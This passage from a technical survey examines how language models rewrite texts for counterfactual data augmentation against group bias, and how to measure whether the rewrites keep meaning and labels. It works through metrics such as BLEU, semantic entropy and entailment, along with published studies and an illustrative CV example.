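Karri and Mallireddy mention semantic similarity in their abstract, but their step-by-step description includes no test for it. A version of Mary's CV that left out her team of six could pass every automatic check if the label classifier still predicted "hired". The human review is also too small to catch rare errors reliably. If 20 out of 1,000 accepted paraphrases are wrong, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 35% of the time.

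More recent work suggests that people still need to check the rewritten texts. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) includes counterfactual versions of job profiles. Unwanted changes were fairly rare, but the researchers had to validate the pairs by hand to make sure the other content stayed the same. They expect ethnic origin to be harder to change than gender, because a foreign university or a career path can hint at it.

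### Limiting the edit to one clause

A prompt can also specify where the model may edit. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses such prompts to test which facts affect a language model's answers, rather than to make training data. The editing model first lists the facts in a passage and proposes an alternative value for each. It then changes one fact, editing only the clauses that state it.

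The prompt includes rules to prevent several common failures. If one phrase states two facts, as in "a gay man", the model must change one and keep the other. It must not return the text unchanged or add anything about the people. It must also comment on whether the new text makes sense and answer yes or no. One worked example changes a charity dinner to a restaurant opening, and the correct answer is no because the passage also describes one guest as a leading donor.

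This works partly because Luo and colleagues first rewrite every passage to call the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" and to state most attributes in separate short sentences, such as "Person 1 is a woman." Without the neutral labels, the model often confused the two people. Ordinary texts are less explicit. Mary's CV, for example, never states her gender directly, so the reader has to infer it from her first name, a pronoun and a college.

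Templates limit the changes even more strictly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), the prompts in each pair share a template and context and differ only in the expression that names the group. No model rewrites the rest, so it cannot change unintentionally. But this method requires text written around a replaceable phrase, which rules out most existing corpora.

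### Swapping words and then adding context

Parihar and colleagues' swap-and-rephrase method, Context-CDA, gives the model more freedom. Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds context to the swapped text and can invent details as it does so.

Poor rewrites are removed using semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it because ordinary measures of uncertainty treat two wordings of the same answer as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. A model that gives answers with different meanings each time it is asked the same question is probably guessing.

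For each swapped text, Context-CDA samples several rephrasings. It puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and adds up the probabilities within each group. With n samples, the score is

SE(x) ≈ −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

where Cⱼ is the group that contains the j-th sample and p(Cⱼ | x) is the total probability of that group. Suppose there are four rephrasings, all equally probable:

| Rephrasings | Probability of each meaning | Semantic entropy |
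|---|---|---|
| All four mean the same | 1 | 0 |
| Three agree and one differs | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Two mean one thing and two another | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 |
| All four differ | 0.25 each | 1.39 |

In the second row, for example, three samples contribute −log 0.75 = 0.29 each and one contributes −log 0.25 = 1.39, for an average of 0.56. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the same idea but groups answers by the distance between their numerical representations rather than by whether they imply each other.

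Parihar and colleagues calculate the score with the small model they will later train, because they want to remove texts that would be hard for this model to learn from. They drop the 30% of texts with the highest scores. They also tried dropping 20%, which kept too many poor texts, and 40%, which risked losing useful variety. Dropping 30% was the best compromise, though it did not give the best result on every measure.

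The filter does little to keep a rewrite faithful to its source, because semantic entropy compares the rephrasings with each other and not with the original text. If all four versions of a CV add the same invented promotion, they agree and score 0. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that a complex but accurate rewrite may score high and be removed. The filter also always removes three texts in ten, whether the batch is good or bad.

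### Leaving the model only a few decisions

GC-CDA (grammar- and context-aware CDA), the system in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, has the language model write much less. It uses rules to find the sentence and the word to change, and uses the model at two points.

Before any rewriting, GPT-4.1 proposes words for each group and a person removes the bad ones. The final gender list has 142 pairs. It leaves out names, job titles and ambiguous words, including "manager" and "manageress", the pair that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had objected to. GC-CDA then goes through the corpus sentence by sentence:

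1. **Filter:** skip sentences that seem historical or political, using keywords and patterns that match years. This avoids false statements about real events.
2. **Target:** work out how many sentences to change so that the groups receive equal mention, and change only sentences about the overrepresented group.
3. **Choose a word:** in 80% of cases, let a language model pick the replacement from the list for the other group, judging grammar, context, naturalness and meaning. In the other 20%, pick at random for variety.
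4. **Check:** ask a language model whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually correct.

The second step uses the Demographic Representation score (DR), which is half the total distance of the groups' shares of mentions from equal shares. If a corpus mentions men 700 times and women 300 times, DR is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Changing 200 of the mentions of men to mentions of women brings it to 0. For comparison, the researchers also use a simpler version that changes each eligible sentence with a probability of one half, which would leave about 350 mentions of men and 650 of women in this example.

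Because the model picks words from a list, it cannot rephrase the rest of the sentence or add to it. But a random pick could still turn "my grandfather" into "my bride", which is grammatical and might pass the final check. The filter is also crude. It may skip a biography because a graduation date matches its pattern for years, and it may miss a historical sentence that has no date or keyword.

A more basic problem is that GC-CDA changes sentences individually and puts them back among the unchanged ones, so a person can be a man in one sentence and a woman in the next. The final check would not detect this because it covers only one sentence at a time. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had swapped whole documents to prevent such inconsistencies.

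### Editing the model's internal representation

All the methods so far decide on new words directly. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, instead change the numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and then turn those numbers back into words. They published the final version as *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2025). In symbols, the rewrite of a text s is

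s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

where enc turns a text into a single list of numbers, f edits the list, and enc⁻¹ turns it back into text. They compared three edits:

- **LEACE** removes gender information, so that a simple classifier can no longer detect it.
- **MiMiC** shifts the representations of one group until their average and spread match those of the other.
- **MiMiC+** does the same and then pushes further in the direction of the other group.

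The last step, enc⁻¹, turns the numbers back into text, but only approximately. One model guesses a text from the numbers. A second model compares the numbers for that guess with the intended ones and corrects the text, repeating this up to 20 times. The rewrite stays close to its source only if similar numbers always represent similar content.

The rewritten texts often change more than the person's gender. One source text is a biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer chosen for a professional list for 2017 and 2018. MiMiC turns him into a "Ms. Wax" whom her peers chose in 2016 and who practises employment, property, bankruptcy and family law. MiMiC+ makes her a family lawyer who deals with child custody. The source mentions none of these specialities.

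Decoding alone causes some of this damage. Avitan and colleagues also decoded biographies without editing the gender, and a classifier trained on the results identified professions with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals. The edit itself causes other changes. The female versions of male doctors' biographies often had "Ms" in place of "Dr."

The method usually changes the gender. After MiMiC, readers judged 86% of the men's biographies to be about women and 82% of the women's to be about men. LEACE is meant to remove gender, but after it was applied, readers took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%, and marked only 8% as unclear. These results make the method more useful for finding out what a model associates with gender than for producing counterfactual texts that keep the facts.

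### The same CV through four procedures

The rules lead to different versions of Mary Evans's CV. The outputs below are made-up examples of what each procedure allows. They assume that the target is a man, that the word list in Context-CDA has no first names, and, for GC-CDA, that the corpus mentions women more often than men.

| Procedure | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Perturber, given "her" and "man" | Mark Evans studied chemistry at Wellesley College, took three years out to raise his children, and now leads a team of six. |
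| LGSA, with the prompt that allows cultural signals to change | Mark Evans studied chemistry at Amherst College, took three years off to raise his children, and now heads a team of six. |
| Context-CDA, after the swap | Mary Evans studied chemistry at Wellesley College, took three years out to raise his children, and now leads a team of six. |
| Context-CDA, after adding context | After studying chemistry at Wellesley College, Mary Evans paused a promising research career for three years to raise his children, and now leads a team of six in a busy laboratory. |
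| GC-CDA, before the final check | Mary Evans studied chemistry at Wellesley College, took three years out to raise his children, and now leads a team of six. |

The perturber would probably keep "Wellesley" because Qian and colleagues don't count words that are only statistically linked to a gender, such as "surgeon" and "pink", as demographic terms. They leave such words unchanged because counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is supposed to break those links. They make an exception for first names, which they do change. The name of a women's college doesn't clearly belong with either group.

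LGSA could produce either college, depending on the prompt. Its group check would accept either one, because "Mark" and "his" are enough to pass.

In the Context-CDA version, the swap changed "her" to "his" but kept Mary's name, so "his children" seem to be someone else's. Llama could also change "his" back to "her", which would undo the swap. The version adds a promising career and a busy laboratory, which an employer might well count in Mary's favour.

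GC-CDA makes the same incomplete swap, because its list excludes names. If the final check rejects the sentence as odd, the original stays in the corpus and the CV contributes nothing to the balance. If the check accepts it, the system counts one more mention of a man, although most readers would still take the candidate to be a woman.

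## Semantic fidelity: changing the group and keeping the rest

Someone who calls a rewrite "faithful" may have any of four things in mind:

1. It changes every reference to the old group. "Mark Evans studied chemistry at Wellesley College" fails, because Wellesley is a women's college.
2. It changes nothing else. A version of the CV that gives Mark a team of nine instead of six fails.
3. It makes sense. A model that turns "coming out as a woman" into "coming out as old" has replaced the group and kept the other words, but nobody talks like that.
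4. It is still true, where truth matters. "King Victor ruled Britain until 1901" reads well and is false. That does no harm to a classifier of film reviews, but a language model might learn it as a fact.

Semantic fidelity in the strict sense means only that everything except the group stays the same. The other requirements need separate tests, because a rewrite can do well on one by failing another. For example, an exact copy of the source preserves all the content, sense and truth but fails to change the group.

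Even a separate test of meaning can be lenient. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) asks raters whether the core meaning survived and, separately, whether the text expresses only the target gender. In the example for the first question, the source describes a seminar that inspired a woman and gave her confidence. The guidelines count the meaning as preserved in the rewrite "She felt motivated after the woman-to-woman seminar", although the source doesn't say the seminar was for women.

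### What similarity scores measure

Nobody can read a million rewrites, so the usual approach is to calculate how similar each one is to its source and discard those below a threshold. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the rewrite's word sequences also occur in the source, from single words up to runs of four. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares that match, then for a rewrite at least as long as its source

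BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

For Mary Evans's CV, ignoring punctuation, this gives:

| Words changed | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| her → his | 0.87 |
| Mary → Mark, her → his | 0.82 |
| Mary → Mark, her → his, six → nine | 0.77 |
| Mary → Mark, Wellesley → Amherst, her → his | 0.69 |

A threshold of 0.75 would reject only the last version, which is correct, and accept the version with the wrong college and three invented employees. Each reference to the original group that the rewriter leaves unchanged raises the score, so a strict threshold favours rewrites that change the attribute only partly. "Nine" also lowers the score less than "Amherst" because it comes at the end of the sentence, where fewer runs of words include it, though its position is irrelevant to fidelity.

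BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A language model represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, and each word is paired with its closest match in the other text. Recall (R) averages these matches over the words of the source, so it falls when the rewrite leaves something out. Precision (P) averages them over the words of the rewrite, so it falls when the rewrite adds something. The final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Replacing "leads" with the synonym "heads" barely lowers the score, as it should, but changing "six" to "nine" can also have little effect because the model represents the two words similarly.

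Embedding similarity turns each whole text into one list of numbers, u or v, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two texts on the same topic can have a high cosine similarity even if they disagree. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) tested whether a faithful text scores higher than one whose meaning has been changed by a small edit. CLIP, one of three embedding models tested, performed poorly on several such edits. Yet simple classifiers trained on embeddings from another of the models, MPNet, distinguished opposite meanings with an average accuracy of 93.5%. An embedding can therefore contain a distinction that has little effect on the cosine, which combines it with everything else in the sentence.

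Two-way entailment is a stricter test than cosine similarity. A model judges whether the rewrite follows from the source and whether the source follows from the rewrite, which can reveal changes that cosine similarity misses. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) reports that one edited advert about energy had a cosine similarity of 0.852 but an entailment score of only 0.003.

The intended change also breaks entailment. "He is a nurse" does not follow from "She is a nurse", so a correct counterfactual should fail an entailment test. A team could first replace every reference to the group with a neutral placeholder in both texts, but that requires a complete list of the references, and the team doesn't know whether the rewriter found them all.

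Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared eight measures of whether content survives a deliberate change of style. On existing test sets, similarity scores agreed reasonably well with human judgments. The researchers then built a test set better suited to the question and concluded that a measure must account for the intended change.

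One way to do this is to compare the output with a human rewrite as well. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which covers the removal of toxic language in nine languages, uses a weighted average of the output's similarity to the source and its similarity to a version written by a person. Copying words that a person would have changed then raises the score less. This method requires people to write the human versions.

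Listing the differences between source and rewrite takes less work, but Draelos points out that such a list consists mostly of intended changes, with the errors scattered among them. The list is more useful if people have already marked the relevant words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses human markings to measure whether a model edited the parts of a text that matter for a decision. The equivalent for CDA would be to measure the share of edits that fall on marked references to the group and the share of marked references that the rewriter edited. If "Mary", "Wellesley" and "her" are marked, the version with a team of nine scores two thirds on both measures. The correct version scores 1 on both, so these measures rank the two versions correctly, whereas BLEU did not.

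### LaMDA against simpler methods

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had people judge separately whether each rewrite changed the group and whether it kept the rest of the text. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, rewrote non-toxic internet comments of 10 to 45 words. Its instructions took the form "make this not about Muslims", so it only had to remove a group, whereas counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) also requires a particular group in its place.

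LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. A program kept the versions that scored above 0.5 on both BLEU and BERTScore, which measure similarity to the original, and in which a classifier no longer detected the group. It then ranked these by the average of the two scores and kept only the top one.

The researchers compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 comments mentioning Islam. Deletion removed listed keywords, and substitution replaced them with Christian terms. The third method was Polyjuice, a general-purpose generator built on the older model GPT-2. The researchers gave it 16 attempts, as they did LaMDA, and ranked its outputs the same way.

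Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. They used four criteria: whether the text was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to Islam explicitly or implicitly, whether the source's label still applied, and how close its meaning was to the source's, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 meant that only the necessary words had been removed, and a 3 allowed a similar or neutral substitute. A 2 allowed an extra detail or a change of meaning. They called a rewrite good if it passed the first three criteria and scored at least 2 for meaning.

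| Method | Fluent | Free of the attribute | Good | Good, with 3 or 4 for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 39.3% |

LaMDA wrote fluently but left a reference to Islam in almost three out of ten rewrites. The last column is more relevant to CDA, since a rewrite can score 2 even if it changes "a Muslim prayer" at the start of a meeting to "a brief political statement". Fryer and colleagues suggest a stricter cut-off for text meant to reduce bias. With that cut-off, substitution's lead over LaMDA grows from 22 to 45 percentage points.

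LaMDA did better on edits that no short list would contain. One comment recommended the views of JPFO, a Jewish gun-rights organisation, giving both its abbreviation and its full name. LaMDA replaced both with those of the National Rifle Association. Deletion, by contrast, removed the quoted words from a complaint that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", leaving three pairs of empty quotation marks.

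Substitution also had an easy topic. Islam and Christianity offer convenient pairs, such as mosque and church. On comments about other groups, the two methods were nearly level:

| Group in the comments | LaMDA, good | Substitution, good |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 58.5% | 80% |
| Judaism | 50.5% | 50% |
| Gay, lesbian and bisexual people | 48.5% | 50% |
| Transgender people | 36.4% | 35% |

The substitution figures rest on only 20 comments per group, compared with 94 to 99 for LaMDA. Fryer and colleagues suggest that scores in the last two rows are low because people often name only the minority, writing "transgender athletes" but just "athletes" for everyone else. If a word list changes "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" (athletes who are not transgender), the topic stays the same, because the new phrase mostly comes up in discussions of transgender people. Plain "athletes" would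 sound natural, but it wouldn't explicitly mention the other group in the corpus.

Many of LaMDA's failures occurred because the ranking put a bad rewrite above a plausible one. Across the four groups, 187 of the 387 top-ranked rewrites (48%) were good. For 105 of the 200 that failed, one rater found a plausible version lower in the ranking, and counting those would raise the success rate to an estimated 75%. This estimate relies on one person's judgment and assumes a selector that chooses as well as that person. But it is consistent with the BLEU table, since ranking by similarity tends to put versions with leftover references first.

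Details from the examples in a prompt can also leak into the output. In an early experiment, one example was about Laurel Hubbard, a transgender weightlifter from New Zealand. LaMDA's unfiltered rewrites of 100 comments included 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. Using more general examples avoided this.

### When a coherent text needs other changes

LaMDA is now several generations old, and later models make fewer crude mistakes. Some of the remaining problems come from the task itself. Karri and Mallireddy use three sentences to show how GPT-4 improves on word swapping in their system, LGSA. In shortened form:

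| Source | Word swap | LGSA |
|---|---|---|
| He mans the grill | She mans the grill | She tends the grill |
| The obstetrician told her patient that she should avoid heavy lifting | The obstetrician told his patient that she should avoid heavy lifting | The obstetrician advised the pregnant patient to avoid heavy lifting |
| The bridesmaids helped her zip up her wedding dress | The groomsmen helped him zip up his wedding dress | The groomsmen helped him fasten his tie |

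"Tends" is a reasonable choice. "She mans the grill" is ordinary English, but some readers hear "man" in the verb, and replacing it loses almost nothing.

LGSA fails on the obstetrician sentence. The doctor is the only person in it whose gender can easily change, and the word swap changes it correctly. LGSA instead removes the doctor's gender and leaves the patient a woman, so its output is a clearer paraphrase that doesn't mention a man. If the target was a man, LGSA's check for words that signal the target group should have rejected this output.

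The wedding sentence is harder to judge. A man can wear a wedding dress, but most readers would find that striking, and nothing in the source was striking about the woman. Replacing the dress with a tie avoids this problem, but a tie is a small accessory, and the word "wedding" is lost too. "Helped him button up his wedding suit" would have kept more of the meaning. The researchers chose all three sentences as demonstrations, so one success, one failure and one doubtful case is a weak result.

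Sometimes a coherent rewrite has to change a second attribute. In one of Fryer and colleagues' examples, a commenter argues that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women don't wear them. LaMDA replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes and the Muslim woman with a Jewish man. The new comment makes sense, but training a model on the pair would mix a change in gender with the change in religion. Similarly, Draelos notes that moving the shaving lather in *The Great Gatsby* from a man's cheekbone to a woman's ankle created an anachronism, because women in the 1920s usually covered their legs with stockings.

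*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad et al., 2026) gives the most detailed rules for such cases. The study used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. GPT-4o rewrote each post for all four combinations of the poster's gender and the other party's. The study used the rewrites to test models' judgments, but the rewriting task is the same as in CDA.

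The prompt asks for the fewest possible changes and tells the model not to change bystanders. If the poster's gender changes, a spouse's gender changes too, unless the spouse is the other party in the conflict. Pregnancy has to move to someone who can be pregnant, along with every symptom and remark that goes with it. In the prompt's example, a man's pregnant wife mentions that she is exhausted, and his sister tells her to stop complaining. When the poster becomes a woman and the sister a brother, the poster becomes the pregnant one. The story is still coherent, but the poster is now the target of the remark instead of a witness to it, which could affect who seems to be at fault. If a swap would ruin the conflict, the model has to answer "shift not logical".

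An edit that successfully changes the group can still have side effects. In one published example, a man posts a complaint that his boyfriend drops used contact lenses around the house. Changing only the poster's gender turns a gay couple into a straight one. GPT-4o also corrected a few small writing errors, although it was told to change as little as possible.

Crowd workers rated 100 of these rewrites and found 97.2% internally consistent. In a separate audit of 50, the text expressed the other party's intended gender every time and the poster's in 92% of cases. These results are much better than LaMDA's, though the task was different. But the crowd workers never saw the original posts, so they could not judge whether the rest of the content was preserved.

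### Words that only look like references

A rewriter can also change words that have nothing to do with the group. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 2,649 Dutch social media posts using two prompts. One listed 85 terms for social groups and told the model to replace any it found with others from the list. The other named attributes such as gender, religion and education, and let the model choose the words.

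When given the list, the model followed it too literally. The Dutch idiom "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black") means to discredit someone. The model treated "zwart" as a skin colour and wrote "iemand wit maken", which is meaningless. It also produced "coming out as old", because age terms were on the list alongside terms for gender and sexuality.

Without the list, the model changed only gender terms in the "coming out" sentence and sometimes changed Dutch names to Arabic-sounding or English-sounding ones, which a list of group terms would miss. But it also mistook a football club's colours for a group term and replaced them with words about education. The prompt was partly responsible, because it allowed changes to almost any attribute. CDA normally fixes one attribute in advance, which should prevent some of these errors, but a model told to change skin colour could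 still misread the idiom.

The language model handled some grammar better than the simpler methods. It could write the equivalent of "a black person" where direct substitution produced "een zwart" ("a black"). A dictionary method turned "speak Dutch" into the equivalent of "speak Latina". Bauer and colleagues give examples of these errors but no error rates, so it is unclear how common each kind is.

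### Combinations that cannot exist

Texts that state several attributes need a further check, because descriptions that are acceptable separately can clash when combined. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 479,066 test items by adding attributes to existing items. They allowed "female employee" to become "older female employee", for example, but ruled out "child female employee".

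For some items, GPT-5.2 returns pairs of old and new phrases instead of rewriting the sentence. Each old phrase must occur exactly once in the item's text. A program can then make the replacements and leave everything else unchanged, much as in word-list substitution. GPT-5.2 also receives a second prompt to look for biological impossibilities, impossible combinations of gender and family role or of age and role, and broken sentences.

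Two experts then checked a random tenth of the items that had passed and confirmed 93.5% of them. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.897, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the sample is representative, about 31,000 faulty items remain in the benchmark. Adding one adjective is easier than replacing every reference to a group, so a model that does the latter would probably leave more errors.

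Such a check has to distinguish text that describes something impossible from text that describes something unusual. Male midwives are uncommon, but a filter that rejected a sentence about one as implausible would remove the kind of text that CDA is meant to supply.

### Drift in the rest of the text

Rewriters also change passages that don't refer to any group. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured this on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal or grammar-only edits.

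The researchers compared word frequencies before and after revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies diverge. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that distorted meaning least, averaged 0.476, and many by GPT-5 mini exceeded 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students usually changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

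In one grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's claim. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Haiku changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. Most of the words are the same or similar, so a similarity score might well miss the reversal.

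These were essay revisions, and the expert comments invited larger changes than a request to swap a group would. The lost pronouns seem to be largely first-person ones, as the models replaced personal experience with impersonal argument. But a rewriter that also dropped "he" and "she" would remove the mentions that CDA tries to balance. Models can also assign a gender to people whose gender the source left open, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes did in *ProText* (2026) when asked only to change a text's style.

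*Compared to What?* warns that innocuous rewording can alter a model's answers about as much as a change of gender does. When it does, a difference between two versions of a text is poor evidence of gender bias. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by inserting the word "standing" where they had inserted "White" or "Black". Across five models, "Black" raised the average score on one task by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008, so the effect in that setting was not simply due to an extra word.

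The danger in training data is that a model's unintended changes will all go in a similar direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them in roughly the same one. This shared direction makes it easier for the rewriter's style to become a clue to gender. A team could give both versions a similar style by having the same model paraphrase the original CVs without changing the group, but this would not restore any facts that the model had dropped or altered.

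## Label preservation: when the old label still holds

A rewrite preserves its source's label if a careful person who saw only the new text and the labelling rules would choose that label. A rewrite can change very little of its source and still need a different label. Copying the source's label is nevertheless normal practice in counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). For example, *A systematic pipeline for diagnosing and reducing gender-stereotype bias in Japanese PLMs* describes gender-swapped training sentences that keep their original sentiment labels.

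The old label can stop holding because the rewriter damaged the words it rests on. If the rewrite of Mark Evans's CV drops the mention of his team of six, "hired" may no longer be right, and a more careful rewrite would have avoided the mistake. The old label can also fail because it depends on the group, as with the scholarship open only to women. In that case even a perfect rewrite doesn't help, and the team building the dataset has to change the label or leave the text out.

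### Labels that depend on the group

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) used the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs of texts that may deserve different labels. Their example comes from toxicity data, where a comment is labeled toxic if it is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. "That's so gay" is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight", because internet users often use "gay" as an insult but not "straight". A classifier that must score both alike will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark.

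In some kinds of data, many sentences have no direct counterpart for some groups. HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, has 553 templates that name a target group. According to Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, only 421 of them exist in the same form for all seven groups in the test. Of the other 132, 81 concern reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, and not every group has such words.

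The correct label for a text containing a reclaimed slur also depends on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and filled them with various slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. One template reads "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", where "another" suggests that the author is a member of the group. If a rewriter made the author an outsider but kept the slur, a harmless post would probably become harmful, and CDA would still label it harmless.

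In medicine, the label is often a diagnosis or a treatment, and some of these depend on sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, excludes 22 case descriptions from its gender swaps because they involve pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. Studies can also exclude cases for social reasons. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* also removed social workers' notes that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not give a comparable situation.

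A dataset can also keep asymmetric pairs and give each half its own answer. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* does this with some of its 123 pairs of medical questions. A calculation of kidney function should give the same result for patients of different races, but changing a patient's location to another part of the world can change the most likely diagnosis.

Other labels depend on the relationship between two parts of a text. In natural language inference, a classifier predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "A woman is playing the guitar" implies "A woman is playing an instrument". If a rewriter changes only the premise, to "A man is playing the guitar", the implication disappears, although each sentence still makes sense by itself. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic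 Balanced Sampling* (2025) changes labels this way on purpose, by prompting a model to make a minimal change to the premise and none to the hypothesis. In CDA, the rewriter has to change the premise and hypothesis together to preserve the label.

Even a complete rewrite can fail if the label records whom a pronoun refers to. In "Tom told Maria that she had won", the winner is clearly Maria. If Maria becomes Mark, the sentence reads "Tom told Mark that he had won", and either man could be the winner. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, groups related texts into sets of four and includes a set only if annotators gave all four texts the same majority label.

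### Pairing only the harmless comments

Garg and colleagues address this by leaving asymmetric pairs out of the counterfactuals. Nobody has a complete list of such pairs, so they tried a shortcut and paired only comments originally labeled non-toxic. If a harmless comment mentions one group, most substitutions of another group will also be harmless, but a toxic comment that relies on a stereotype may stop being toxic when the group changes.

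They tested the shortcut with a relative of CDA. Their method gives the counterfactual no label at all and instead penalises the classifier for scoring the two texts differently:

Loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary error on a comment x with label y, and f(x) is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic. The raw score behind that probability is g(x), and x′ is the same comment with its identity words randomly replaced. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The table shows how much the predicted probability changed, on average, when the researchers swapped identity words in short comments:

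| Training method | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| CDA with copied labels | 0.127 | 0.155 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments only (λ = 1) | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Penalty on all comments (λ = 1) | 0.007 | 0.010 |

For non-toxic comments, a smaller change in score when the identity word is swapped is better. For toxic comments, some of the original change was correct, because some comments are toxic only when they are about a particular group. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments was supposed to preserve those differences, but it removed nearly all of them. Garg and colleagues trace this to the way the classifier represented identity words. If it represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically in harmless comments, it does the same in insults. With a stronger penalty, still applied only to non-toxic comments, the average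 cosine similarity between identity words was 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the original classifier.

They also examined the errors of a classifier trained with the strongest penalty on all comments. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had recognised, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It correctly classified 20 that the original had got wrong, none of them asymmetric. The classifier was a small network from 2018 with one fixed representation per word. Current models represent a word differently in each context, so they may be better at treating "gay" as an insult in one sentence and a neutral description in another.

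The shortcut also has exceptions. A harmless comment about "black power" is more likely to become toxic if "black" is changed to "white". Garg and colleagues add that in other tasks, such as sentiment classification, the label may be less useful for identifying asymmetric pairs.

In CDA, using only non-toxic sources can also skew the balance of labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments about a group are toxic, and a team adds 4,000 rewrites, all of them non-toxic. The toxic share falls from 30% to 6%, and the group's name becomes evidence that a comment is harmless. This may help if the classifier predicts toxicity too often when the name appears, but it can easily overcorrect. Fryer and colleagues also started from non-toxic comments, so their label agreement of 96.3% is a poor estimate of the agreement for rewrites of toxic comments.

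### What an instruction to the rewriter proves

Prompts often tell the model to keep the label, but that instruction is little proof that the model did so. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) show this in *People Make Better Edits*, although their edits were meant to change the label. They compared human edits of sexist and hateful texts with edits by ChatGPT, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. They gave every edited text the opposite label without checking it, partly because the prompts for ChatGPT and Flan-T5 had asked for that change.

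The human edits were the most useful training data overall, followed closely by ChatGPT's. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best on texts from new sources. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each model for each task and found that 57% of the automatic edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech still deserved the original label. ChatGPT's edits failed to change the label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech.

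Many of these edits were too small to change the label. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still sexist. But the number of changed words does not fully explain the failures. In the sexism data, Flan-T5 changed an average of 2.6 tokens per text and ChatGPT changed 11.6. People changed 2.4, but their changes were more effective.

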